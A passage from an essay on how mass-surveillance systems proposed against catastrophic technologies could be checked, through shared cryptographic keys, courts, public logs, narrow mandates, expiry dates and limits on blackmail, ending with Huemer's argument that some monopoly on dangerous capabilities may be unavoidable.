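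*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) argues that such tools can improve the trade-off between privacy and usefulness but are not complete solutions. Somebody still has to decide which questions the police may ask, because the method that finds buyers of laboratory equipment could just as easily find people who attended three protests.

### Sharing the keys

Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should operate only when several independent parties give permission. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting a secret key among them. Suppose there are five keyholders, any three of whom can unlock the recordings. In a toy version, the secret is the number 7, which the designers hide as the starting height of the curve

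*y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*²

They give each of the five keyholders one of the curve's heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type, so any three keyholders can work out that its height at zero is 7. Two keyholders learn nothing useful, because for every possible height at zero there is a curve of this type that passes through their two points. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

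Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of approving an abusive search and decides independently. The chance that at least three approve is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If each keyholder would approve a legitimate search with 95% probability, the search still goes ahead 99.9% of the time. In theory, this greatly improves safety with almost no loss of speed.

Collusion can wipe out the gain. If a president appoints three of the keyholders and they do whatever the president wants, an abusive search goes ahead whenever the president wants it, which is 10% of the time if the president is no more likely to want one than the other keyholders are. Emergency powers can do even more damage. If the law lets any one keyholder act alone during an emergency, the chance that at least one of the five approves an abusive search is 41%, about four times as high as with a single keyholder.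 The president may also be the one who decides what counts as an emergency.

A shared key doesn't protect information copied before it is encrypted, so the people who make and repair the cameras need supervision too.

### Courts, logs and narrow mandates

An independent court can refuse a search or end a programme, but it needs to hear from someone other than the government. The court that kept renewing the NSA's telephone programme heard only the government's side for years. A court also depends on other people to enforce its decisions. A leader whose police are loyal machines could ignore a ruling, so a judge might need a direct way to stop the machines. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI could require approval from several high-ranking officials, and that judges could possibly veto them.

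Public logs help outsiders notice abuse. Each entry can include a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later one. Newspapers and foreign governments that keep copies will notice the changes. The coalition could publish the number of searches immediately and the details after a delay, to avoid warning people under investigation. The log should also include rejected requests, because repeated attempts can succeed. If a government made 100 abusive requests, and the five keyholders judged each one independently with a 0.9% chance of approval, at least one would succeed about 58% of the time. But a log records only searches that go through the official system, and a report of abuse is of little use if it appears after a coup.

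A narrow mandate limits what the system may be used for. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as preparing to cause a pandemic, and not the use of the same cameras against tax evasion or unpopular opinions. Governments can stretch a written mandate by calling their opponents terrorists, so physical limits are more reliable. A sensor that detects only a certain pathogen cannot record a political meeting, whoever controls it. Such sensors work for threats that people can specify in advance, but a black-ball technology might come as a surprise.

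### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to decide again whether to keep a programme. Section 702 of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has such a date. Agencies use the section to collect the electronic communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year. In 2026 Congress repeatedly postponed the date, and Guariglia (2026) complains about this in *The 702 Ultimatum* on behalf of campaigners who wanted a warrant requirement. According to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), efforts to extend the law temporarily again then failed, and it was about to lapse on June 12.

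Even a lapse would not have stopped the surveillance immediately, because a court authorises the collection each year and companies must keep handing over communications until that authorisation runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The government said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on the programme. Officials who depend on a system this much have a reason to keep renewing it.

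The deadline did give critics a chance to bargain for reforms, which a permanent law would not have done. But a dominant power would need something stronger to make its promise to close the system believable, such as tags that stop working unless several independent parties renew them. In the 100-year comparison, closing the system after 20 years reduced total risk from 10.4% to 3.0%, so a reliable expiry date could be worth more than many other safeguards.

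### New openings for blackmail

A power that watches everyone collects material that it, or anyone who steals the material, can use to make threats. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from microphones it had hidden in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to make him kill himself. In 2015 the U.S. Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, which the government had collected partly to find out which employees were vulnerable to blackmail.

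The Panopticon would hold far more than this. If it had 34 million officers and one in 10,000 was willing to sell recordings, there would be 3,400 sellers. Their most valuable customers might be people who wanted to influence the system. Someone could use embarrassing recordings to blackmail three keyholders into unlocking everything, or a judge into stopping an investigation.

A policy of refusing threats offers little protection against the blackmail of officials. A government can build a reputation for never paying a group with a pathogen, because other groups can see whether it pays. But an official who gives in to a blackmailer does so secretly, to protect a marriage or a career, and the government may never find out. The harm from conceding falls mainly on the public, so the official has much less reason to refuse than the government does.

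Control of the system would be another source of leverage. Hackers who got into it could threaten to turn police drones on a city, or to shut down the monitoring for a week and let every plotter know. Forethought points out that if AI from a single project designed most military systems, those systems might share vulnerabilities, so an attacker who found one could take over many systems at once. The more a dominant power relied on its surveillance, the more it would concede to keep it running.

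Deleting recordings quickly would reduce the danger. A system that kept them for two days instead of two years would hold less than 0.3% as much data for a thief to steal. But investigators who received a threat in December could no longer look back to see who had grown a pathogen in March.

### Is some monopoly unavoidable?

Huemer (2020) gives the opposing view in *The Case for Tyranny*. Huemer, a libertarian philosopher, says he has no good answer to the argument. He goes further than Bostrom, arguing that if technology keeps getting cheaper and more powerful, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything.

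Huemer doubts that governments can restrict each dangerous technology separately, because there may be too many to anticipate. He also doesn't expect defences to keep up, since destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalls that during the Cold War, U.S. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build enough missiles to overwhelm it. Huemer concludes that everyone, especially government officials, may have to accept close monitoring, and he asks readers for a better idea.

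One reader answered that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group that wanted to destroy a whole people, which makes the state an existential risk too. Huemer agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't address the danger from individuals. If attack is far easier than defence, giving everyone the same capabilities would arm the people who want mass destruction, and somebody would have to keep those capabilities from them. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing powerful AI among many parties to prevent a takeover, but concedes that wide distribution is also dangerous.

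The argument supports a monopoly on particular capabilities, however, which doesn't have to belong to one person or government. A group of states could control the means of making pathogens while separate bodies commanded the armed forces, controlled access to surveillance data and heard complaints. Forethought proposes a similar division for AI, with strict oversight of weapons development but wide access to general abilities such as strategic planning, so that no small group can outthink everyone else.

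How far this division can go depends on the weapon. If making it requires rare materials, the monopoly can be narrow and most people will hardly notice it. If anyone can make it at home with help from a capable AI model, the same general abilities that protect people from a coup would also help attackers, and whoever enforced the monopoly would need to watch nearly everyone.
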